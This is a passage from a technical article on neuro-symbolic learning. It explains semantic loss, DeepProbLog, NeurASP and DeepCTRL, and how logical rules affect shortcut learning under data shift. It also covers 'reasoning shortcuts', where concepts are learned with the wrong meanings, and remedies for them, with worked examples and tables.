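where the sum runs over every combination x of true and false outputs that satisfies α. The formula treats the outputs as independent, as if the network flipped a separate weighted coin for each one.

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of three labels is true, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

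- Only the first label is true: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- Only the second label is true: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- Only the third label is true: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The rule therefore holds with probability 0.582, and the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.541. If the network becomes more confident and gives the labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the rule holds with probability 0.961 and the loss falls to 0.040. The loss would be the same if the 0.98 belonged to a different label, because the rule doesn't specify which label is right.

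Since this term needs no labels, it can also train the network on unlabelled examples. The table shows how much this helped on ordinary test sets.

| Dataset | Labels used | Accuracy without semantic loss | Accuracy with semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| Handwritten digits | all | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Clothing | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% |
| Clothing | all | 89.9% | 89.8% |
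| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 91.0% | 90.9% |

Semantic loss brings large gains when labels are scarce. Much of the gain on the digits seems to come from making the network's predictions more confident, since training with an older penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3% accuracy with 100 labels. With all the labels, semantic loss made almost no difference. Xu and colleagues explain that a network trained on every label already satisfies the rule on nearly all its training examples, so the loss is almost always zero.

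A model that relies on a shortcut can still satisfy the rule. If it recognises waterbirds by the water, it can give "waterbird" a probability of 1 and every other label 0, which makes the loss zero. If the same bird stands on land, the model may give "landbird" a probability of 1, and the loss is again zero. Unlabelled photographs could strengthen the shortcut, because the extra term rewards the model for becoming more confident in whichever label it already rates most likely.

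Semantic loss has more effect when a rule connects many outputs. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path between two points on a small grid by marking which edges belong to it. The rule required the marked edges to form a valid path. Adding semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%, while accuracy on individual edges fell from 85.9% to 83.1%. Almost a third of the outputs still broke the rule. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, warn that a penalty during training cannot guarantee compliance on new inputs. A guarantee requires a separate layer that checks or corrects the outputs whenever the model runs.

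### Deriving the label from recognised concepts

In a neuro-symbolic model, a rule can do more than penalise the label, because the label can come from the rule itself. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define such a task by its input, concepts, labels and prior knowledge. In their driving example, the input is a dashcam image, the concepts include "red light" and "pedestrian", and the label is whether to stop or go. The knowledge includes the rule

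red_light ∨ pedestrian → stop

where ∨ means "or". The network recognises the concepts and the rule determines what follows from them.

DeepProbLog puts this idea into a programming language. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, started from ProbLog, a logic language in which facts have probabilities, and let neural networks supply some of those probabilities. Their standard example is adding two handwritten digits when the training data give only the sum:

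addition(X, Y, Z) ← digit(X, N₁), digit(Y, N₂), Z = N₁ + N₂

Here X and Y are images, and a network estimates which digit each one shows. Suppose the images show 0 and 1, so the label is 1. Training on this example has four steps:

1. The software finds every way to derive a sum of 1, namely 0 + 1 and 1 + 0.
2. The network reads the images. It gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and the second image 0.2 and 0.6.
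3. The software calculates the probability of the label as 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50.
4. The loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.693, and its gradient passes back through the calculation into the network.

Increasing the probability that the first image is a 0 raises the probability of the label by 0.6 per unit, compared with 0.2 per unit for a 1. Training therefore favours the correct digit even though nobody labelled the digits. Manhaeve and colleagues could then reuse the digit network to add longer numbers without further training.

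*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses answer set programming instead, in which a solver finds every solution that satisfies a set of rules. The researchers trained a network to read pictures of Sudoku puzzles, then used the rules of Sudoku to correct its readings. After training on 15 pictures, the network alone read 15% of test boards correctly. Rejecting readings that repeated a digit in a row, column or box raised this to 49%, and also rejecting boards that had no solution raised it to 71%. To solve a variant in which the same digit may not appear a knight's move apart, they added a rule and kept the same network.

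Rules can also change the network itself. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a network to solve Sudoku puzzles given as text. With ordinary training on about 63,000 puzzles, it solved 29.1% of the test puzzles. Training with the rules raised this to 66.5%, although the network did not use the rules during the test.

### Giving a rule an adjustable weight

The developer usually fixes a penalty's weight before training, which is awkward if the rule holds for some data and not for others. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepCTRL, which lets the user change the weight after training.

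The model has two encoders, one for what it learns from labelled data and one for what it learns from the rule. In each training step, the software picks a number α between 0 and 1, usually near one of the ends. It multiplies the rule encoder's output by α and the data encoder's output by 1 − α, then passes both to the part of the network that makes the prediction. The loss uses the same weights:

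L = α · L_rule + ρ(1 − α) · L_task

L_rule measures how badly the prediction breaks the rule, L_task measures the ordinary prediction error, and ρ keeps the two losses on a similar scale. Because the model was trained with many values of α, the user can choose one later without retraining.

One of their rules is that a patient with higher systolic blood pressure should have a higher predicted risk of cardiovascular disease. A yes-or-no rule like this has no useful gradient, so the software raises the patient's blood pressure by up to 10% and makes a second prediction:

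L_rule = max(0, ŷ − ŷ′)

Here ŷ is the original predicted risk and ŷ′ is the predicted risk at the higher pressure. If the risk falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when the pressure rises from 130 to 140, the penalty is 0.10. If the risk rises, the penalty is zero.

### Which shortcuts can a rule exclude?

A rule can exclude a shortcut only if using the shortcut would break the rule on some examples and training checks the rule on those examples. The table sorts rules by what they constrain.

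| What the rule constrains | Example | Shortcut it can exclude | Shortcut it leaves available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Every mallard is a waterbird | One that makes the outputs contradict each other | One that makes all the outputs wrong together |
| The path from concepts to label | The label depends only on the feet and bill | Using the background directly for the label | Using the background to recognise the feet |
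| Permitted evidence | Nothing outside the bird may count | Using the background at any stage | A false clue inside the bird's outline |

A model might recognise the species from the bird but decide between "waterbird" and "landbird" from the background. For a mallard on land, it might give "mallard" a probability of 0.9 and "waterbird" only 0.14. The rule that a mallard is a waterbird fails only if "mallard" is true and "waterbird" is false, so it holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.226. The semantic loss is 1.49, and raising the probability of "waterbird" to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09.

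But lowering "mallard" to 0.14 would also reduce the loss, to 0.13. The rule shows that the outputs contradict each other but not which one is wrong, so labels are needed to determine that. The rule also has no such effect if every mallard in the training data is on water. In principle, unlabelled photographs of mallards on land could solve that problem even when the spurious correlation in the labelled data is perfect, because semantic loss doesn't need labels.

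A stricter kind of rule specifies which concepts can determine the label. If a program derives "waterbird" only from webbed feet and the shape of the bill, the background can't directly affect the label. However, the network that recognises webbed feet can still learn to look for water. Marra and colleagues point out that a symbolic program can show exactly how the concepts led to the label, but not how the network arrived at the concepts. Without labels for the concepts, the network may also give them the wrong meaning, for instance by treating pedestrians as red lights. The next section discusses this problem.

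If the attribution map is accurate, a rule about evidence, such as the one against using pixels outside the bird, would stop the model from using the background to recognize webbed feet as well as to predict the label. DeepCTRL's blood-pressure rule doesn't need an attribution map, because it is tested by changing the input and checking the output directly. The rule also restricts whether evidence can raise or lower a prediction, so it can exclude a shortcut that treats high blood pressure as a sign of health.

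### Do rules improve accuracy when the data shift?

Seo and colleagues tested that case with 70,000 patient records, half of them from people with cardiovascular disease. More than 70% of patients with a systolic pressure above 129.5 had the disease. The researchers called patients "usual" if they had high pressure and the disease, or low pressure and no disease, and "unusual" otherwise. They trained the model on a source dataset with mostly unusual patients, then applied it without further training to three target datasets.

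| Dataset | Usual patients | Unusual patients | Share of usual patients | Rule weight α with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6,007 | 14,018 | 30% | 0 |
| Target 1 | 20,000 | 6,009 | 77% | 1 |
| Target 2 | 6,000 | 6,009 | 50% | between 0 and 1 |
| Target 3 | 4,000 | 6,009 | 40% | about 0.5 |

Predicting disease whenever blood pressure is below 129.5 is a shortcut that would be right for 70% of the source patients but only 23% of those in Target 1. As α rose from 0 to 1, the trained model's error fell steadily on Target 1 but rose on the source data, where an ordinary model without the rule did better at every value of α.

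This is good evidence that a rule can help when it conflicts with the shortcut. The rule looked harmful on the source data, so accuracy there was misleading in the way the first section described. The researchers plotted the errors as curves without giving exact values, so the size of the benefit is harder to judge. They had also used the diagnoses to sort the patients, which guaranteed that the rule would suit most of Target 1.

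A similar test used weekly shop sales, with the rule that sales should fall when the price rises. The researchers trained models on items whose correlation between price and sales was below −0.2, then tested them on a broader group with correlations below −0.1. The average error was 0.045 with the rule and 0.050 without it. When they trained on the broader group instead, the rule gave no advantage, with an error of 0.042 compared with 0.041 without it.

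In both tests, someone has to choose α for the new data. Seo and colleagues found the best values by comparing errors, which requires labels from the new setting. They suggest choosing α by how often the predictions satisfy the rule, which doesn't require labels. This worked for a simulated pendulum, whose energy must always fall because of friction, but would be riskier for a rule that holds for only some patients.

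For images, the best evidence concerns a different kind of shift, a change in the number of objects. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on problems with fixed rules. The models had to add two handwritten numbers, combine a row of binary digits with the logical operation XOR, or check whether all objects of the same shape had the same colour. The researchers fine-tuned the models on images with few objects and tested them on images with more. The models were accurate on familiar numbers of objects but failed on larger ones, even though the prompt stated the rule.

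Chen and colleagues' alternative, VLC, uses a vision-language model only to recognise the objects. A logic circuit then applies the rule exactly. For example, if the model reads the numbers in a picture as 640 and 280, the circuit adds them to get 920. VLC was consistently more accurate than the other approaches on images with more objects. Two other systems also separated recognition from reasoning, but one left the reasoning to a language model and the other to code that a language model had written. Their results varied between tasks, so separating the two steps was not enough by itself to give consistent results.

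This shows the value of applying a known rule exactly, but VLC doesn't use the rule to train the recognition model, so its answers still depend on how accurately that model reads the digits. If the model reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all six digits in 640 and 280 correctly only 94% of the time. The shift changed the number of objects without reversing a spurious correlation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the circuit would help against a misleading background.

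*Super-CLEVR* (2022) used computer-generated scenes to test other shifts, such as more complex images and changes in how often concepts appear. It found that a model was more robust when it separated reasoning from perception and took into account uncertainty about the objects it perceived. In *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025), DeepObjectLog did better on shifted data than neural networks designed to recognise separate objects, and better than a neuro-symbolic model with the same logic but no component for separating objects. Both results suggest that robustness depends on the quality of perception as well as on the rules.

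*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) provides evidence against a general benefit. It compared neuro-symbolic models trained on particular datasets with a prompted general-purpose model that recognised the symbols and passed them to a program. Adding 3% random noise to the images reduced the trained models' accuracy much more than the prompted model's. On one arithmetic task, noise too slight to make the images harder to see reduced the trained models' accuracy below the prompted model's. Both approaches used symbolic reasoning, so the rules did not prevent the trained networks from overfitting to the appearance of their training images.

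### What happens when a rule is incomplete or wrong?

Even a true rule can make training worse. Yang and colleagues repeated the shortest-path experiment with several sets of rules. In the runs with rules, they replaced the usual loss on the labels with one that favoured outputs satisfying those rules. Each row of the table adds to the rules used in the rows above it.

| Rules used in training | Valid paths | Answers that avoid removed edges | Correct answers |
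|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 32.9% | 22.4% |
| The edges must form a simple path | 96.6% | 36.3% | 28.9% |
| The path must be connected and as short as possible | 100% | 45.7% | 40.1% |
| The path may not use removed edges | 30.1% | 70.5% | 22.7% |

The last rule is part of the task, because a path cannot use a removed edge. Adding it made the network better at avoiding removed edges, but it reduced correct answers from 40.1% to 22.7%, almost as low as without rules. Yang and colleagues think this happened because the removed edges differed in every example, which made the rule hard to generalise. Adding more true rules may therefore not help, so a developer needs to test their effect.

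A rule with missing exceptions can lead a model to rely on the background that the rule was meant to exclude. Suppose a program derives "waterbird" only from webbed feet, and the training data include coots, which are waterbirds with lobed toes. If the network correctly gives a coot only a 2% probability of having webbed feet, the label "waterbird" also has a probability of 2%, and the loss is 3.9. Training would then push the network to raise its probability of webbed feet for coots. If most coots are pictured on lakes, the easiest way to do so may be to respond to the water.

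If the rules make a correct label impossible, its probability is zero and the logarithm of that probability is undefined, so NeurASP's training method assumes that every training label is possible under the rules. DeepProbLog can be less strict. In one example, Manhaeve and colleagues write a program that allows for some sums being random noise and learns how many are. A programmer could allow for exceptions to a rule in the same way, but a model with too much freedom to make exceptions could ignore the rule.

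A rule that holds for some data can fail for other data. When Seo and colleagues applied their sales model to items whose sales rose with their prices, its predictions became much worse, and the best setting was α = 0, which turns the rule off. Being able to do this is an advantage of DeepCTRL over a fixed penalty. With a program like VLC's, someone has to rewrite the rule.

### What do rules cost?

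According to *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022), most neuro-symbolic methods that start from given knowledge need a complete set of rules written by hand. The paper's system, NSIL, learns the rules and trains the recognition network together, using only the final labels. A person still has to list the possible values of the concepts used in the rules and limit the kinds of rule the system may consider.

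Learning rules from the data takes less work than writing them by hand, but the learned rules protect less against shortcuts. NSIL searches for a short program that agrees with its examples. If every waterbird in those examples is on water and "water" is an available concept, the rule "water → waterbird" is short and fits perfectly. A person could easily read and reject such a rule, but the system would have no basis for rejecting it.

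Calculating with rules can also take a lot of computation. In the shortest-path task, each of 24 edges may or may not belong to the path, so there are 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million. Adding up the probability of every valid combination directly would be slow, so Xu and colleagues convert the rule into a circuit that does repeated parts of the calculation only once. In the circuit, "and" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition. Once the circuit exists, the time needed to calculate the loss and its gradient grows in proportion to the circuit's size.

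Marra and colleagues note, though, that the circuit can grow exponentially and that calculating the probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. No known method can do this calculation efficiently in every case. DeepProbLog built a new circuit for each training example in the digit-addition task, which made it much slower than NeurASP. But NeurASP lists the solutions one by one, and Yang and colleagues found a million Sudoku puzzles too many to train on. Approximate methods can help by calculating upper and lower bounds on the probability and stopping when the bounds are close enough.

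Many useful rules add little computing time. Xu and colleagues noticed no extra computing time for the rule that exactly one label is true. The blood-pressure rule needs one extra prediction per patient, and in Seo and colleagues' test it lengthened each pass through the data from 3.33 to 3.45 seconds.

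## Can a model obey every rule and still have learned the wrong concepts?

A neuro-symbolic model can predict every label correctly and obey all its rules even though its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. For example, the driving rule from the previous section makes a car stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should.

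A reasoning shortcut can occur without a spurious correlation. Better data would have exposed a shortcut such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs, but a training set with every combination of lights and pedestrians would not help here, because the swapped model makes the right decision in all of them. An attribution map might not help either. In a picture with a pedestrian and no traffic light, the map for "stop" could correctly highlight the pedestrian, since only the name of the concept is wrong.

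### When does the wrong meaning matter?

Swapping two concepts doesn't matter if people need only the labels and the rules never change. But one reason to build a neuro-symbolic model is to reuse its concepts under new rules, and a swap can then be dangerous. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. In the table, the ambulance must still stop for pedestrians and uses the swapped model to recognise them.

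| Scene | Concepts the swapped model reports | Decision under the ordinary rule | Decision under the emergency rule | Correct decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | none | go | go | go |
| Red light only | pedestrian | stop | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

All four decisions are right under the ordinary rule, but two are wrong under the emergency rule, and one of those sends the ambulance towards a pedestrian. The emergency rule is sound, and the program applies it correctly.

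The same fault makes explanations misleading. If the car stops for a pedestrian, the model gives a red light as the reason. The fault also undermines formal verification, in which software tries to prove statements such as "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian". The proof applies to whatever the network labels "pedestrian", so it could succeed without establishing anything about people on the road.

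Further training can build on the mistake. If developers add a rule about stop signs, the network may learn to treat stop signs as red lights too, because both lead to the same decision. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often reasoning shortcuts occur in real applications, but many studies have found them in models trained in the standard way on benchmarks.

### A formal definition

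The formal definition compares the true concepts in an input with the ones the network reports. Let g be the true concepts, such as "no red light, one pedestrian", and let f(x) be the network's output for the input x. The *concept mapping* α describes what the network reports, on average, for inputs with the same true concepts:

α(g) = average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g

Let β be the part of the model that derives the label from the concepts, and β* the correct way to derive it. A concept mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

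1. α(g) differs from g for at least one combination of concepts.
2. The network is able to learn α.
3. β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The third condition means the wrong concepts still produce the right labels. For the swapped driving model, α(no red light, pedestrian) = (red light, no pedestrian), and β gives "stop" for both.

In their original 2023 analysis, Marconato and others applied the term to the network itself when it fitted the labels as well as possible but did not recognise the concepts correctly. The newer definition also covers a network that correctly recognises every combination of concepts in the training data but would misread one that is missing from it. For example, if no training picture shows a pedestrian at a red light, the network may misread the first such scene.

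### Two small tasks with different outcomes

Suppose a model receives pictures of two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and must compute their XOR, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The training labels give only the XOR, not the digits themselves. The same network reads each picture separately, and we can assume for now that it treats all pictures of the same digit alike.

The network can then read 0 and 1 correctly, swap them, call every digit 0 or call every digit 1. The last two always give an XOR of 0, which is wrong when the digits differ. But swapping 0 and 1 never changes whether two digits are the same, so a network that does this gets every label right while misreading every digit.

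The training loss can't distinguish the two solutions even before training has finished. Let p be the probability of "1" that the network gives a picture of a 1, and q the probability of "1" that it gives a picture of a 0. For a pair with one of each, the probability of the correct label is

P(y = 1) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A network that swaps the digits has p = 0.1 and q = 0.8, which gives 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.74. Because the two values are equal, the solution that training reaches depends on chance, such as the random starting weights.

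One labelled concept is enough to distinguish the two networks. If someone labels a single picture of a 1 as "1", the cross-entropy on that picture is 0.105 for the first network and 2.30 for the second, so training now favours the correct reading.

By contrast, adding two digits from 0 to 9 leaves no reasoning shortcut, even without digit labels, if the training data contain every pair and the same network reads each picture separately. To get 0 + 0 = 0, the network must read 0 as 0. Given that, 0 + 1 = 1 forces it to read 1 as 1, and so on up to 9.

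A 2023 result by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, which Marconato and colleagues explain, generalises this. It applies when one network reads k parts of the input separately. The rule has to give a different label for each value when all k parts have that value. Addition passes this test because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. XOR fails because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. If the rule passes, the concept error shrinks as the label error does:

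concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/k)

With two digits, this guarantee's bound on the concept error falls only by a factor of 10 when the label error falls by a factor of 100.

The guarantee for addition also depends on which pairs the training data contains. Suppose it contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could then read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

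The next table compares label accuracy with concept accuracy in these examples, assuming all combinations are equally common. The last column shows the result of using the same concepts for another task.

| Training task and what the network learned | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, with red lights and pedestrians swapped | 100% | 50% | 50% under the emergency rule |
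| XOR, with 0 and 1 swapped | 100% | 0% | 50% when adding the two digits |
| Only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, with all four digits misread | 100% | 0% | 25% when adding any two of the four digits |
| Addition of all pairs, with the digits read correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### What determines the number of wrong solutions?

We can count the reasoning shortcuts in a small task by going through every mapping the network could learn and keeping those that give the right labels:

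number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[ β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data ] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the mapping α gives the right label throughout and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 removes the correct mapping from the count. The count covers only mappings that assign one definite set of concepts to each combination, and it depends on the rules, the training data, the network's architecture and the training objective.

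Some rules produce labels that identify the concepts more precisely than others. Take two yes-or-no concepts, a and b, and a network that reads them together. If the label is 2a + b, each of the four combinations has its own label, from 0 to 3, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is "a or b", as in the driving rule, three combinations share the label "stop". The network can mistake any of these three for another and still get the label right, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings, 26 of them wrong. In general, M combinations with the same label multiply the number of mappings by M^M.

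More varied training data reduce the number of mappings that fit. If the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, there are ten ways to read 4 and 5 and six ways to read 3 and 2, so 60 mappings fit. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, and therefore of 4, which leaves six mappings. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the other two digits and leaves only the correct mapping. More pictures of the original two sums would not rule out any of the 60.

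The architecture can matter even more. In the XOR task, a network that reads both pictures together can assign each pair of digits to any pair with the same XOR. That gives 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, 15 of them shortcuts, compared with one shortcut when the network reads the pictures separately. The change is far larger for addition, where ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and a network that reads both digits together could reassign those pairs in 10¹⁰ ways without changing any sum. The guarantee for addition therefore depends partly on the choice to have the network read each digit separately.

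Reading objects separately is harder in a street scene, where software first has to find the pedestrian and the traffic light. Developers can use a separate object detector, but its mistakes then affect the concepts.

Switching to another neuro-symbolic method doesn't reduce the count. DeepProbLog, semantic loss and similar methods give the same label for any definite set of concepts, so they all have the same shortcuts of this kind, although they can differ when the network is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues report that, for probabilistic methods like these two, if the count is zero, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. Some methods based on other kinds of logic lack this guarantee.

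The problem is worse if the system learns the rules as well as the concepts, as NSIL, described in the previous section, does. Errors in the rules can then cancel out errors in the concepts. Labelling the concepts helps, but the system may still learn the wrong rules.

### Can developers find the problem before training?

Counting the concept mappings that satisfy the rules can warn developers, before they train a model, about reasoning shortcuts that label accuracy can't reveal. This is difficult because the number of possible mappings grows extremely fast with the number of concepts. rsbench, a collection of benchmark tasks released in 2024 to study these shortcuts, includes a tool called countrss that estimates the count. It turns the conditions on a mapping into a logical formula and uses an approximate solver to count the solutions. It assumes that the network processes each concept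 separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask the simpler question of whether the intended mapping is the only one that fits. They treat each class the network distinguishes as a variable and each concept name as a possible value. The rules and training examples constrain the values, as in a Sudoku puzzle. A solver then excludes the intended mapping and searches for another that satisfies the constraints.

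In one example, a network distinguishes four kinds of picture, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The data show only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Even if each number can be used only once, eight mappings from pictures to numbers fit the data. If the second picture is labelled 1, the third must be 2, but the first and last could still be 0 and 3 or 3 and 0. Labelling either of those as well leaves only the correct mapping.

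One quick check for shortcuts is to swap each pair of concepts and see whether the constraints still hold. Ten digits require only 45 swaps, whereas there are more than 3.6 million ways to assign ten names. Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, every swap must break a constraint. They also show that a task can pass this check and still have shortcuts. For example, suppose three symbols should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each to be one more than the symbol before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks a constraint, but the readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both fit because they shift all three symbols by the same amount.

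No known method can quickly determine, for every task, whether it has shortcuts. Checking that a wrong mapping fits is quick, but proving that no such mapping exists may require searching a huge number of candidates. Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. Choosing, from a given list, the smallest set of extra constraints that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

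Takemura and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks from rsbench. The solver stopped after 10,000 solutions, so larger counts appear as "at least 10,000". In the third column, several classes can share a concept name, while in the fourth, each name must occur exactly once. To repair a task, the software repeatedly picked a wrong mapping and fixed the meaning of one class to exclude it. The last column shows how many meanings it had to fix when classes could share a name, as in the third column.

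| Task | Classes | Shortcuts if names can repeat | Shortcuts if each name occurs once | Meanings fixed to remove all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (digits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (digits) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (digits) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (digits) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | not achieved |
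| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | not achieved |

Each search took about half a second or less. On the digit tasks, fixing one or two meanings was enough, so the rules did most of the work. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the software had to fix as many meanings as there were classes, which amounts to telling the model what every concept means. (Choosing at random which shortcut to exclude and which meaning to fix repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, with about seven fixed meanings, but failed on both driving tasks.)

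The large counts may overstate the problem. For the visual logic and driving tasks, the researchers used only two to eight artificial examples per task, and they also simplified Kandinsky. More examples can only rule mappings out, so using the full training data might reduce a count of 10,000 but could not raise a count of zero.

The method also assumes that the network sorts its inputs into the right classes and that only the names of those classes could be wrong. The analysis could therefore miss faults in a network that processes several objects together, or one that classifies some pedestrians as red lights and others correctly.

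### Labelling some of the concepts

The most direct remedy is to label concepts as well as final answers and penalise the network for getting the concepts wrong. For XOR, one concept label is enough if the network treats all pictures of a digit alike. A more flexible network might memorise the labelled picture and keep swapping the digits in the others.

In the worst case, people would have to label examples of every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, that is about 2.1 million combinations (2²¹). Having the model process each object separately reduces this number, because a label for a pedestrian in one scene then applies to pedestrians in others. Developers can also get labels from a large pretrained model, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

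A developer could rename the concepts after training. This works for the XOR model, since comparing a few pictures with the digits it assigns them shows that its "0" means 1. Renaming fails if the network has merged two concepts. For example, if it outputs "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, changing the label won't separate them.

### Adding rules or training on several tasks

Another remedy is to add rules. Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that red and green lights can't appear together. If the training data include a pedestrian at a green light, the model that swapped the concepts reports red and green lights at once, which breaks the new rule. But someone has to find a true rule that separates the confused concepts. No such rule is available for addition, because changing the rules would change the task.

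Training the same network on several tasks has a similar effect, because its concepts then have to satisfy the rules of every task. This requires an extra set of labels, and how well it works depends on which tasks are chosen. Suppose the training data again contain only the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. If the model must also predict whether the first digit is larger, the earlier misreading fails, because it reads 3 and 2 as 1 and 4, which makes the first digit smaller. But a model that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 would still satisfy both tasks.

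Marconato and colleagues recommend pairing the sum with the product instead, and they claim that this leaves only the correct reading. That isn't quite right for these two pairs, because both operations ignore order. A network could swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, and still get 9 and 20 for the first pair and 5 and 6 for the second. Four readings therefore fit, and adding the comparison as a third task removes the three wrong ones. Remaining shortcuts are easy to miss even in an example this small, so it is worth checking for them with a solver.

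### Reconstructing the input

Reconstruction needs no extra labels. Developers add a second network, a decoder, that redraws the input from the concepts, and they penalise the model when the result differs from the original. If the model classifies both 2 and 4 as "3", the decoder receives the same concept for both digits and can't redraw both accurately.

Reconstruction rules out shortcuts that merge concepts. MNIST-Half, for example, trains on 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One of its two shortcuts maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the other maps them to 4, 1 and 2. The first merges 2 with 4, and the second merges 3 with 1, so reconstruction should exclude both. But it doesn't rule out the XOR swap, because a decoder can learn to draw a 1 whenever the concept is "0".

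The decoder also makes the model larger and harder to train. Redrawing a handwritten digit is fairly easy, but redrawing a street from a list such as "green light, pedestrian" is not. The developer would at least need to separate the pedestrian from the background first, which may require outlines or boxes.

### Making the model report its uncertainty

If developers can't remove a reasoning shortcut, they can still try to find out which concepts it affects. Neuro-symbolic models tend to be confident about wrong concepts too, so their confidence usually doesn't reveal the problem. BEARS, a method that Marconato and others introduced in 2024, trains several concept networks with an extra loss term that encourages them to find different solutions, then averages their answers.

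Suppose one network identifies pedestrians and red lights correctly and another swaps them. For a picture with only a pedestrian, the first gives "pedestrian" a probability of 1 and "red light" 0, and the second does the reverse. Averaging the two networks gives 0.5 for each concept, which shows that the labels and rules don't determine what these concepts mean. If both networks agree about green lights, the average for that concept stays close to 0 or 1. The decision for the picture is still "stop", because either network's predictions lead to it.

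A single network usually can't do this, because most neuro-symbolic models treat concepts as independent given the image. If one network gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, the model would calculate a 25% chance that neither was present, so "stop" would have a probability of only 75%. Training on the labels would penalise this justified uncertainty.

BEARS needs no concept labels, but developers have to train several networks. Five to ten were enough in the experiments that Marconato and colleagues summarise. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single, more complex network and matched or improved on BEARS in how well its stated confidence reflected its accuracy. With either method, agreement between solutions doesn't prove that a concept is right, since they may all share the same mistake.

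Uncertainty also reduces the number of concept labels needed, because people can label the concepts for which BEARS's uncertainty is highest instead of choosing at random. This worked better than using the uncertainty of an ordinary neuro-symbolic model, which is often uninformative.

### Anchoring each concept to a few examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, try to get more out of each concept label. (The main title is the same as that of Ross and colleagues' paper on penalising gradients, but the method is different.) Their network turns each input into a list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its *prototype*. The network then assigns concepts to new inputs by their distance from the prototypes:

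P(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ_c′ exp(−d_c′²)

Here d_c is the distance from the input's point to the prototype of concept c, and the sum is over all the alternatives. If a picture has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "3" and 4 from the prototype for "8", and these are the only options, the probability that it is a "3" is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 95%.

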